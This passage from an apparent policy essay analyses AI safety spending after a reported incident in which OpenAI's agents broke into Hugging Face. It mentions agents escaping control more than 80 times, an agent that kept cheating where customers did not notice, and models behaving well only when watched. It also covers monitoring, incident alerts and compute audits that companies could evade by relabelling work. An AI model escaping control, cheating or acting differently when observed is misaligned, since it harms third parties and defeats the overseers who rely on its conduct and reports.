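OpenAI changed its practices well before California sued. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements. According to Forlini, the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

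OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy on what to do when a model becomes dangerously capable, and giving more computing power to research on how its models reason.

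This was only partly a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 21 July, more than two weeks before the finding about Astra, OpenAI had announced strict controls that slowed its research. The break-in therefore explains the first restrictions, but OpenAI's statements do not show how much of the rest would have followed from Astra alone.

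### Where a company stops spending

Since the break-in, some effective altruists have argued that a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. The company has no reason to move away from this equilibrium, and will tend to return to it if someone else disturbs it. They conclude that anyone who does safety work the company would soon have done itself achieves almost nothing, whether the company employs them or a donor funds them.

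In the first section's example, x units of safety spending avoid 100·ln(1+x) units of harm. If the developer bears a share s of the harm, a further unit of safety spending saves it 100s/(1+x). If a unit of capabilities work earns it r, it stops spending on safety where 100s/(1+x) = r, which gives a baseline of

x = 100s/r − 1

The original example had s = 0.1 and r = 1. Suppose the lawsuits and bad publicity after the break-in double s, the developer's share of the harm, to 0.2.

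| Share of harm borne | Earnings per unit of capabilities work | Baseline | A lab that spends 12 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3 above |
| 0.2 | 1 | 19 | 7 below |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 3 above |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 8 above |

In the second row, the lab does the same safety work as before and still avoids about 256 units of harm, but none of that work is additional any more. If the lab raises its spending to 19, it avoids another 43 units of harm and still gets no credit under the counterfactual criterion. A donor can accept this result, because the extra 7 units of spending need no grant. Someone judging the lab's past should use the baseline of the time, because 3 units of its safety work before the break-in were additional then.

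The last two rows show why a scandal may not raise the baseline for long. If capabilities work becomes twice as profitable, the baseline falls back to 9 even though the developer still bears the larger share of the harm. A boom can also make a lab look more generous when it has changed nothing. OpenAI faced both pressures in July. In the week after it disclosed the break-in, Sam Altman was in Washington to press for a speedy rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

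### Whether outside money replaces company money

Suppose the baseline is 9 units of work and a donor pays for 5 units identical to the company's own. The company still wants 9 units in all, so it pays for only 4. The total stays at 9, and the company can spend the money it saves on something else, such as capabilities. The donor would have to fund more than 9 units to raise the total. If the donor funded 12, the company would fund none and the total would rise by only 3.

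The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to people who take safety jobs. If an engineer accepts $400,000 out of concern for safety, and the company would otherwise have had to pay $600,000 for someone equally good, the engineer has in effect given the company $200,000. That is small compared with a leading developer's budget, and anyone who trusts the company to use its money well might consider it a benefit.

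The conclusion about donors depends on outside work being identical to company work, which it rarely is. Transformer reports that less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips used for AI. Today an outside researcher cannot train a leading model, or monitor one inside OpenAI without permission. Outsiders are more likely to contribute a method. Suppose a donor pays for research that doubles what each unit of company spending achieves, so that x units avoid 100·ln(1+2x) units of harm. With s = 0.1 and r = 1, the company spends 9.5 units instead of 9, and the harm avoided rises from about 230 to 300. The company displaces none of the donor's work unless it would have invented the method itself.

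The argument also depends on companies knowing where their best balance lies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI passed up a cheap precaution that a company interested only in profit would have taken, so it was spending less than its baseline.

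California's explanation fits the argument better. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. If so, the company may have accepted the risk because it expected to bear little of the harm. The decision on 27 June looks more like a misjudgement by a few people on duty than a calculation about profit, but the choice to monitor only some of the work was presumably deliberate.

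A company that overlooks cheap precautions is unlikely to notice every time a donor makes one of its projects unnecessary. The safety team would probably keep its budget for the year and move on to the next problem. Donor funding more plausibly displaces company spending over several years and for finished products. If a donor pays for a good monitoring tool and gives it away, few companies will build their own.

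Who does the work also matters, as the argument's defenders accept. An engineer who cares about the danger may fix a problem that another would only hide. In the earlier example of the cheating agent, the company would have paid for a remedy either way, but its choice of engineer determined whether the agent kept cheating where customers did not notice. The right comparison for someone considering such a job is with the person who would otherwise get it.

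Timing can matter as much as quality. OpenAI extended its monitoring in August, and if someone had persuaded it to do so in June, Hugging Face might have escaped the attack. Yet the argument implies that a donor gains little by funding work that a company would produce a couple of months later. OpenAI also might not have extended its monitoring that summer if nothing had gone wrong.

### Warnings and the response to them

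A second equilibrium arises from how companies and governments react to visible failures. An alarming incident makes them more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become rarer, people worry less and the effort declines. A donor who prevents incidents may therefore cause companies and governments to do less, even if no company would have done the work the donor funded.

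The size of this effect depends on how companies respond to incidents. Suppose a company would have 24 incidents a year with no safety work, each unit of work prevents one, and the company does 2 units for every incident that still occurs. It settles at 16 units of work and 8 incidents. If a donor adds 3 units, the company reduces its own work to 14, for a total of 17 units and 7 incidents. The reduction offsets two-thirds of the gift, but the remaining third still prevents one incident a year. The company would offset the whole gift only if it always adjusted its work to keep incidents at a fixed level it would tolerate.

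Real responses are slower and less regular than this. People also adjust safety effort only in response to dangers they can see. If a model behaves well only because it has learned that it is being watched, incidents and safety effort will both fall while the danger remains. Research on that problem, or on long-range approaches to alignment, changes the number of visible incidents very little, so it would not lead to a matching cut in safety work elsewhere. Both versions of the argument therefore count against the bank's fix but not against the deception study from the first section.

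### Whether preventing small failures removes useful warnings

Some effective altruists go further and suggest that preventing small failures could do harm. They distinguish three stages. At first, AI systems are too weak to take over the world even if nobody restrains them. Later they could do so, but safeguards hold them back. Finally, safeguards no longer work, and a system is safe only if it is motivated to behave well. A failure in the first stage is survivable and might frighten governments into a treaty or strict laws. If companies prevent every such failure, the first one anybody notices may come too late. On this view, researchers should develop ways to contain AI now, but companies should perhaps not use them fully until the second stage.

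The proposal's supporters have large reservations about it. They consider the harm from early safety work slight, even though that work may prevent small failures that might have prompted people to prevent a bigger one. They also admit that they do not know when the second stage will begin. A company that mistimed the change by a few months could have weak safeguards on a system able to take over, and the value of another warning seems small compared with that risk.

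The events of 2026 give the idea some support. OpenAI did not stop its test after the private alert in June, but it paused training after July's public break-in. Prosecutors, journalists and rivals all responded to an event they could see. Quietly containing the agents would have brought no subpoenas, and the baseline would probably not have moved.

But not all of the reaction favoured safety. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how dozens of companies, led by the AI chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to build free tools for defending computer systems. Days earlier, many of the same companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models whose weights anyone can download. Many safety advocates worry about these models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Every side can use a warning to lobby, and the side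 with the most money may benefit most.

Real failures that warn governments also harm people. Hugging Face and the customers whose data the agents reached did not agree to be harmed for the sake of a warning, and the next victim could be a hospital. Someone who thinks extinction is at stake may accept that harm in exchange for the warning, but this resembles the practice California objects to, in which a developer's experiments harm outsiders.

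Companies can get warnings without anyone being harmed. OpenAI learned about Astra's hacking ability from its own evaluations, and the finding led to stricter rules although Astra had attacked nobody. Monitoring can produce warnings as well as prevent failures, because a company that doesn't watch its agents may never learn what they have done. The claim that safety work removes warnings applies mainly to work that prevents failures without recording them.

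Companies could also disclose more of the failures they already know about. According to California, OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents. Publishing the rest would have provided more warnings without any further loss of control. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such incidents quiet, since each one could become evidence in a lawsuit. A donor who wants governments to see more warnings could therefore fund a campaign for a law that requires companies to report these incidents.

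## Counting safety compute: Anthropic's 6 per cent and the proposals to pace AI development

Subtracting the baseline from a lab's safety work requires knowing how much safety work the lab does. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. R&D compute is the computing power it uses for research and training, as opposed to serving customers.

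The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two cover how much of the company's research AI now does and how well the company oversees its agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) points out that Dario Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown only days earlier. A slowdown would need something outsiders can check, and Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

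### What the 6 per cent includes

Anthropic's 6 per cent figure for safety compute excludes work that makes models more capable as well as safer, and it excludes the compute used by the company's safety classifiers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

By that definition, the 6 per cent excludes most work on product reliability. Training that stops a model from inventing fees also improves the model, so it would belong in the other 94 per cent. The figure also excludes the classifiers that screen conversations for advice on nerve agents. It could include research on resisting jailbreaks, as long as that research adds nothing to what the model can do, and it could include the deception study.

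Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of these exclusions. But the criterion for excluding work is whether it helps capabilities, not whether a profit-seeking company would have done it anyway. Research on prompt injection could count towards the 6 per cent even though banks will pay for it, so the figure does not estimate additional safety work.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort because, as Anthropic pointed out, safety research usually needs less of it than training a leading model does. Suppose a fifth of a lab's researchers work on safety, and each uses a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capabilities. Safety research then uses 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 units for every 0.8 units of capabilities research, which is 5.9 per cent of the total. A lab with a fifth of its researchers on safety could report almost the same figure as Anthropic. A single week may also be unusual,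 since a large training run would lower the safety share while it lasted.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all R&D compute used for such research, in which case it would not measure safety work.

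### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In 2023, OpenAI pledged much more: 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years for superintelligence alignment (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Superintelligence alignment is the problem of getting AI systems far more capable than people to behave as intended, so the bank's fix could not have counted towards the pledge.

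In August 2024 Sam Altman restated the commitment on X as allocating at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. "Safety efforts" could include the bank's fix and the screening of customers' conversations, so OpenAI could meet much of the new commitment with work it needed to do for its products.

The two versions also apply the 20 per cent to different totals, the earlier to the company's original compute and the later to all its current computing resources. If a company's compute doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the original amount is then only 1.25 per cent of the total. Read literally, the later wording therefore promised far more compute, but for a much looser purpose.

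The numbers below are for an invented lab that uses 100 units of compute for research, training and safeguards. The wide count includes everything the lab calls safety, and the narrow count applies Anthropic's two exclusions. The additional-only count subtracts the baseline.

| Use of compute (illustrative) | Units | Wide count | Narrow count | Additional only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability work that also makes models more useful | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
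| Running misuse classifiers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Research on jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Research on deception | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All other research and training | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safety share** | | **23%** | **6%** | **5%** |

Under the wide count, the lab could say it had exceeded a 20 per cent pledge without reassigning any chips. The narrow and additional-only totals are close, but only 3 units appear in both. The narrow count includes 3 units that the lab would have funded anyway because of customers or the threat of lawsuits, and it leaves out 2 units of classifiers that the lab runs mainly to protect strangers. The lab could calculate the wide and narrow totals from its own records, but the additional-only total requires guessing what a different company would have done.

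### Slowing research by limiting its compute

Much of the interest in these figures comes from people who want AI development to go more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" the automation of AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it.

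By November the proposals had become more specific. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, and then move much of that compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety. It illustrates the proposal with an example company.

| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
|---|---|---|
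| Capabilities research, including customer traffic later used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research takes 64 per cent of all compute at first and non-capabilities research takes 4 per cent. Excluding customer traffic, non-capabilities research therefore has 4 of the 68 points of R&D compute, or 5.9 per cent, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. After pacing it has 11 of 30 points, or 37 per cent. But the share would have risen to 17 per cent even if the company had kept safety research at 4 points and only cut capabilities research to 19. The safety share can therefore rise because capabilities work shrinks, without any increase in safety work. Supporters of pacing would welcome that, but a donor hoping for more safety research might not.

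In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

How much a cap slows progress depends on how much research relies on compute rather than on labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

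labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same and capabilities compute fell from 66 to 20 points, progress would continue at (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 per cent of its earlier speed. The slowdown could be larger, because AI agents now do part of the labour and also need compute. Tadepalli argues that growth in R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The evaluator METR had attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, but Tadepalli puts that share below half after accounting for the extra compute. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on compute would slow progress more than it would if METR's figure were correct.

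### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

A cap on capabilities work gives companies a strong reason to label that work as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore look for a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but it would leave the company no compute for safety research or for serving the public. Serving the public spreads both power and knowledge of what models can do.

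Their definition therefore exempts some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The restriction to narrow work matters because broad research on safer training, or broad product improvements, can easily produce a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemption if auditors found either category too hard to apply.

They would also rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt capabilities work by mistake. Suppose a company has a cap of 20 units and 10 further units of work that nobody can classify with confidence. If auditors wrongly count the 10 units as capabilities work, the company has to give up 10 units of something, perhaps a useful safety project. If they wrongly exempt them, the company does 30 units of capabilities work under a cap of 20. The second mistake is clearly worse if the goal is to slow AI down,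 but preferring the first makes estimates of how much a lab does for safety too low.

Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how auditors classify work that uses very little compute. This is sensible for a limit on compute, but it means that a valuable study of deception that used so little compute would hardly affect the accounts.

Dean and Larsen use a similar definition. They count compute as capabilities compute if the work it is used for has any positive effect on capabilities, even if that work also improves safety. Research counts as non-capabilities work only if its benefit to capabilities is minimal. They admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

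### How an audit would work

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every plan for pacing AI development needs audited accounts of compute, including plans that restrict something else. For instance, if a government told companies to wait before using a new model in their own research, a company could break the rule on chips nobody was monitoring.

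Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log every job that runs on its chips. An entry for a research job would list the job's owner, the code and datasets it used, and any other jobs or agents it started. An entry for customer use would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on that text. The entry would also include the conversation unless the customer had a zero data retention arrangement, which regulated businesses fought to keep.

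The company would next convert the compute from its different chips into a common unit and use AI and people to sort the jobs into categories. It would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish first under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and later through a channel with real liability for false statements, such as financial reports.

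Because the 30 projects would be a random sample weighted by compute, they could expose large-scale relabelling. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of its non-capabilities compute, the chance of at least one mislabelled project in the sample would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If it had mislabelled only 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent in each report. An expert would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from a description the company wrote.

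Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme could work against a company determined to cheat, which might, for example, run experiments on somebody else's chips. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, it is more than the 4 per cent their example company uses for non-capabilities research before pacing. Auditors could then tell if a company had ignored its cap, but not if it had doubled its safety research.

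The public may also have to take the auditor's word for much of this. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. A developer could object to publishing descriptions of its research projects for the same reason, particularly when a project could be classed as either safety or capabilities work.

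### Whether an effect on capabilities can stand in for motive

The test in the pacing proposals is how a piece of work affects capabilities, while the counterfactual criterion is whether a company interested only in profit would have paid for it. The table gives the likely result of each test for the kinds of work in the earlier cases.

| Work | Likely place in the pacing proposals | Would profit pay for it? |
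|---|---|---|
| Training agents to finish long tasks more reliably | Capabilities | Yes |
| Reducing hallucinations by teaching a model more facts | Capabilities | Yes |
| Training a model to say "I don't know" | Uncertain | In part |
| Connecting the bank's chatbot to its list of fees | Narrow product development | Yes |
| Research on prompt injection | Narrow safety | Yes |
| Research on jailbreaks | Narrow safety | In part |
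| Running misuse classifiers | Safeguard classifiers | In part |
| The deception study | Narrow safety | Probably not |

Training a model to say "I don't know" is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. It teaches the model no new facts, but an agent that can tell when it is unsure needs less supervision and can do more. An auditor who preferred to err on the side of capabilities would probably count it as capabilities work.

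The two tests give the same result for work that makes models more capable, since customers will nearly always pay for it. Removing that work from a safety total therefore removes a large part of the baseline, including the safety scores that Ren and colleagues found to rise with capability. The tests give different results for prompt injection. A defence against hidden instructions may not make the model more capable, so it can count as narrow safety work, but the bank would refuse to buy an agent without one.

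They can also disagree in the other direction. Training on human feedback was a good candidate for donor funding when researchers invented it, but it turned out to make models much more useful. An auditor who foresaw this would have classed it as capabilities work.

The effect test is much easier to apply. An auditor can read the code, look at the data and compare a model's scores before and after a change, but cannot observe the company that would have existed if its founders had cared only about money. For pacing, the effect is also the right thing to test, because a discovery that speeds up AI development does so whether the researchers wanted to make money or prevent a disaster. As a measure of how much credit a lab deserves, the test is incomplete, because it excludes only part of the work that a purely commercial company would have funded anyway.

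It could also discourage some good safety work. Under a cap, an alignment project that slightly improves the next model has to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same limited compute. A lab afraid of falling behind would probably cut the alignment project first, even if the project would have reduced risk far more than it sped up progress.

### What a required minimum would add

A government could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's proposals include minimum shares for transparent safety research and for customers. Gan also notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

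ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a minimum that takes effect when models reach a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital costs. To set the score, ptd compares the $700 billion of damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in the 2026 Binance hack, and assumes that the danger from AI doubles with every 5 points on the index. Chernobyl did roughly 117 to 233 times as much damage, which is about seven or eight doublings. Starting from the 169 points of the strongest public model at the time of the hack, that gives a score of 203 to 208. ptd admits that the reasoning is heavily simplified and that 25 per cent would not be enough, but thinks companies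 might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

The invented lab shows how little such a rule might change. Under the wide count it already spends 23 per cent on safety, so it could comply by relabelling another 2 units of reliability work. Under the narrow count it would need 19 more units. If lawsuits and escaped agents would have led it to raise narrow safety research from 6 units to 15 by the time the rule took effect, the rule would be responsible for only 10 of the 19. If they would have led it to 25, the rule would add nothing, just as a safety standard doesn't change how much Tsoy's travel agencies invest if it is below what they would choose for themselves.

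Lawmakers could ask each company to show that the safety work would not have happened without the rule, as some schemes for carbon offsets and research tax credits try to do. Without such a test, a minimum measured in compute favours the safety work that uses the most compute. A lab short of its target in December could run the same safety evaluation thousands of times, while a careful theoretical study would barely help it comply.

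A cap on capabilities research is less exposed to this problem. Developers clearly want to use more than 20 per cent of their compute on capabilities, so a company that keeps to the cap has changed its behaviour, whatever it does with the freed chips. But the cap does not ensure that those chips go to safety. In Dean and Larsen's example, 32 of the 46 percentage points taken from capabilities work go to customers and 7 go to non-capabilities research.

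### Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra compute for safety should come from. The model has one lab, which initially uses 50 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe, but may not reduce service to customers by more than a fixed amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

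The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. It covers the 18 months from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI if the lab keeps its starting shares. Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance. The results follow from such judgements and are not forecasts.

Capabilities research in the model speeds up with the square root of its compute. If the lab halves that compute, research runs about 29 per cent more slowly, and the 18 months become about 22 because the lab's total compute keeps doubling every six months. Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example what it learns by studying models already in use. The other half also grows with a square root, so if s is safety's percentage share, the rate of learning compared with the start is

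0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5)

The value customers get from a given model also grows with the square root of their compute. In the main case, the regulator lets them lose 11.5 per cent of that value. Their share of compute, i, can therefore fall from 45 per cent to 35.2 per cent, where √(i/45) = 0.885. Moving those 9.8 points to safety raises its share to 14.8 per cent. By the formula, this almost triples safety's compute but produces only about 36 per cent more learning. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

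Better timing adds a smaller gain. If the lab does most of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent, with the same loss to customers. Early findings protect people throughout the more dangerous months that follow, and customers lose less because the models they are giving up are still fairly weak. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

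Taking the compute from capabilities research instead would slow the arrival of dangerous models, giving safety researchers more time to prepare. At the 14.8 per cent allocation, a unit taken from capabilities research removes about 25 per cent more danger than a unit taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the 18 months, when capabilities research stops and its chips become available to customers. The better source therefore depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. If they could use enough to raise their share above 63.5 per cent, the compute should come from customers alone. Otherwise, some should also come from capabilities research.

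This threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute instead of 50, it should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers, which points towards slowing research. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's own share could be below 64 per cent. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan assumed rather than measured. Other plausible assumptions move the threshold as low as 43 per cent, or so high that capabilities research should always contribute.

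At this level of sacrifice, timing matters more than the choice of source. Under the best-timed rules Gan tested, also letting the regulator cut capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.9 percentage points.

Whether safety research also advances capabilities matters much more. Gan considers a regulator who must fix the lab's shares before knowing how safety research works, and tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research does nothing for capabilities, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with the best fixed shares for that case. Where safety research does advance capabilities, ignorance can add 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute, because such research partly makes up for the delay and lost service it causes, and a regulator who knew this could have asked for more of it.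 Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capabilities would eliminate the 5.9 points, but knowing whether it is weak would not reduce them.

This is a good argument for auditing effects on capabilities, whatever the lab's motives. But the model assumes that the regulator can see what each unit of compute is for and that the lab has no aims of its own, so the lab never relabels a project. It also compares every rule with a baseline in which the lab keeps safety at 5 per cent for the whole 18 months. If a scare like the Hugging Face break-in would have pushed the lab to 10 per cent anyway, about half of the increase to 14.8 per cent would have happened without the regulator.

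## How carbon offsets and research tax credits test what would have happened anyway

A government that wanted to pay AI developers only for safety work they would not have done anyway could learn from two older schemes. The United Nations issues carbon credits to projects that are supposed to need the credits to go ahead, and officials judge each project separately. Since 1981, the United States has given companies a tax credit for research spending above a base amount set by formula.

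### How a project qualifies for carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, lets rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere. An Indian wind farm, for example, earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it is expected to save. It can sell the credit to a European company, which may then emit an extra tonne. If the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the trade increases global emissions. The scheme therefore requires "additionality", its term for the counterfactual criterion.

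The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the test. A project that is the first of its kind passes at once. For any other project, the developer first lists realistic alternatives, including the same project without credits. The alternatives must generally be legal, so a project fails if it is the only option that complies with a law most people obey.

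Next, the developer usually calculates the project's rate of return without income from credits. The project passes this step if the return is below a benchmark, such as the return investors normally require, and stays below it under reasonable changes to the assumptions. If credits would be the project's only income, the developer only has to show that some alternative costs less.

The developer can instead show that a barrier, such as a shortage of trained technicians, would prevent the project but leave at least one alternative possible. The last step is a check on common practice. If similar projects already exist without credits, the developer has to explain why this one is different, perhaps because a subsidy has since ended.

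### How many projects would have gone ahead anyway

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) identified some unnecessary credits without estimating anyone's profits. Using data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits, they looked for pairs built in the same state and year in which the farm with credits was at least as large, as windy and as close to the grid as the one without. If the farm without credits was worth building, the other would almost certainly have been profitable without them too.

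For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm built at Jangi in 2011 had credits. That year, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without credits, on a less windy site farther from a substation.

Calel and colleagues found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 farms, which accounted for 52 per cent of the credits. The true share is probably higher, since a farm can be profitable even if there is no worse farm nearby to compare it with. Officials gave these farms more credits than a lottery would have, partly because the Indian authorities favoured large projects in good locations. A hidden advantage, such as cheap finance, might explain why a few of the worse farms went ahead. But the results held up when the researchers compared only farms in the same village or with the same type of developer.

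*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects under several schemes and estimated that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real emission cuts. The share was 11 per cent for efficient cooking stoves and 25 per cent for preventing deforestation, while Chinese wind farms showed no significant cut. These figures do not measure additionality alone, because part of the shortfall comes from exaggerated savings, such as when households kept using their old stoves.

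The best result, 68 per cent, was for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste. A factory has no commercial reason to destroy the gas, so officials can be fairly confident that it wouldn't without credits or a law. But Calel and colleagues cite evidence that some factories ran overtime to make more of the gas, because the credits were worth more than the refrigerant. Paying AI developers to repair dangerous models could similarly reward them for building more such models.

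### How applicants make a good project look bad

A developer knows its own costs and plans better than any official does, and small changes to a forecast can reverse the result of the test. A wind farm that costs $100 million and should earn $10.5 million a year for 20 years has a return of 8.4 per cent, so it fails the test if the benchmark is 8 per cent. If the developer reports expected earnings of $9.45 million a year, 10 per cent less, the return falls to 7.0 per cent and the project passes.

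A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2008 suggests that some Indian developers prepared two balance sheets for their projects. Parekh (2011), in *Wikileaks confirms Indian projects are non-additional*, quotes the cable's account of a banker who said that the balance sheet for the bank showed the project was viable without carbon credits, while the other showed it was not. The banker also said that no bank would finance a project that was viable only with credits, because approval was too uncertain. The projects that most needed the credits were therefore among the least likely to get built.

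The chairman of the scheme's board replied that it had followed stricter guidelines since 2008 and rejected many Indian and Chinese projects, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits System Tarnished by WikiLeaks Revelation*. But *How additional is the CDM?* (2016), a study for the European Commission, concluded that 85 per cent of the projects it covered were unlikely to deliver cuts that were both additional and correctly counted. With credits included, many Chinese wind developers reported returns just over the 8 per cent benchmark, and very few reported returns just under it. About 70 projects reached the benchmark by assuming credit prices of up to €17, when the median assumption across all projects was €10. This doesn't prove cheating, since developers may have dropped projects that fell short even with credits.

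Companies also know how fast they plan to grow. *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (Chen, Ryan and Xu, 2025) found that Chinese manufacturers' emissions rose by 49 per cent after they started projects meant to reduce them. It attributes 35 percentage points of the rise to fast-growing companies being more likely to join, and 14 points to growth that the projects made possible. A subsidy for reliable AI agents could have a similar side effect if it let developers sell the agents for riskier tasks.

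### Paying for research above a base

The American research credit is calculated without predicting what each project would earn. Under the regular credit, a company receives 20 per cent of its research spending above a base amount. For older companies, the base is the share of sales they spent on research in 1984–88, multiplied by their average sales over the previous four years. The base cannot be less than half of current research spending.

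A company that spent 5 per cent of sales on research in the 1980s and now averages $1 billion in sales has a base of $50 million. If it spends $80 million on research, it receives 20 per cent of the $30 million above the base, or $6 million, and another $1 million of research would earn it $200,000. But if it spends $120 million, the minimum, which is half of current research spending, raises its base to $60 million. Each extra dollar of research then raises the base by 50 cents, so another $1 million earns only $100,000. The minimum sets the base for nearly all companies that use this version of the credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026).

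Companies can instead claim 14 per cent of their research spending above half of their average for the previous three years. A company that spends $100 million every year then receives $7 million a year, even though its spending never rises. If it spends an extra $10 million in one year, it receives another $1.4 million. But the extra spending also raises its average for the next three years, which reduces its later credits by a total of $700,000. The net gain is only 7 per cent of the extra spending, or slightly more if the company values money now above money later.

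GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that a substantial part of the research tax credit paid for research that companies would have done anyway. The Congressional Research Service now considers the credit no better at targeting new research than a flat credit on all research would be.

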